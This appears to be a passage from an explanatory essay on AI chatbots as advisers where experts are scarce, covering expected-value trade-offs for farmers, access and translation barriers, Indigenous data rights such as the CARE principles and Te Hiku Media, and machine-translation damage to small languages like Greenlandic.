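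Farmers can face even greater shortages of advice. Krishna reports that government extension workers reached fewer than 10% of Indian farming households in 2018–19. It can then make sense to follow an adviser who is often wrong. Suppose the right spray saves 8 bags of maize if used today but only 4 if used next week, the wrong spray saves none, and any spray costs as much as one bag. Following a chatbot that answers at once and is right 60% of the time gains the farmer 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8 bags on average, while waiting a week for an officer who is right 90% of the time gains 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6.

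The comparison changes if bad advice does harm of its own. If the wrong spray also destroyed 10 bags, the farmer would lose 0.2 bags on average by following the chatbot (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 − 1), and doing nothing would be better. In medicine, mistaken reassurance could do this kind of harm by keeping someone from making a long journey to hospital. Whether a chatbot is better than nothing therefore depends on the harm its errors do as well as on the shortage of doctors.

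People with the fewest advisers may also be unable to ask a chatbot. In Krishna's survey of 2,068 small farmers in two Indian states, 86% of men but only 39% of women had a mobile phone. Language is another barrier. Many voice services turn speech into text, translate it into English for the model and translate the answer back, and each step can introduce errors. ASHABot's software once transcribed a Hindi question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law. GPT-4 inferred the error, but some ASHAs stopped asking important questions by voice.

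### Who may speak for a people, and in its language

Indigenous communities often ask who has the right to pass on a piece of knowledge, as well as whether it is true. In some communities, certain stories are only for women, for men or for a particular season. The organisation Local Contexts provides labels that communities can attach to recordings and documents to explain such rules. It would be wrong for a chatbot to repeat one of these stories to everyone who asked, even if it did so accurately.

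In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance was responding to an open data movement that had concentrated on making data easy to find and reuse. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. People who work with the data should be able to show how they support Indigenous peoples, and should put those peoples' rights and wellbeing first. A community could therefore let a developer use its recordings for a dictionary but not for a commercial chatbot.

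The principles are not laws, and they don't settle who within a community may give permission. They are also hard to apply after a model has been trained, because a developer cannot easily remove one people's stories from it.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can build its own AI and control the data used to train it. In 2018 it held a competition in which people read Māori phrases aloud, and collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train a speech recogniser that, by 2024, transcribed Māori with about 92% accuracy. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian rather than the owner of the recordings, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. The people who contributed recordings had listened to the station for years, so they had reason to trust Te Hiku before it had an AI they could test.

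OpenAI trained its speech system Whisper, released in 2022, partly on more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that the company had used the language without the Māori people's consent, an objection that doesn't depend on how accurately Whisper transcribes it.

Outsiders can also lose a community's trust without using AI. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux tribal council banished the Lakota Language Consortium, which had recorded elders for years and then claimed copyright in the teaching materials. The main dispute was over who owned the materials, not whether they were accurate.

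AI's mistakes can also damage a small language, because few people can correct them. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation. The site's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked to close it, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Developers often train translation systems on Wikipedia because small languages have little other text online, so errors in machine-translated articles can end up in the training data for later systems.

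In December 2024 the Montreal Gazette reported on AI-generated books for sale online that offered to teach Abenaki, Mi'kmaq and Mohawk. Learners don't know enough of the language to check such a book themselves, and if fluent speakers are few and elderly, there may be nobody nearby to ask. Unlike the book, a fluent speaker would have a track record and standing in the community.

Language communities have also made different choices about working with AI companies. In 2023 Iceland's government announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, with volunteers rating and correcting its answers. Like Māori, Icelanders feared that young people would stop speaking a language that computers handle badly. But Icelanders have their own state and, unlike Māori, no recent history of outsiders suppressing their language in schools. That may be why they were more willing to work with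 a foreign company on their language.
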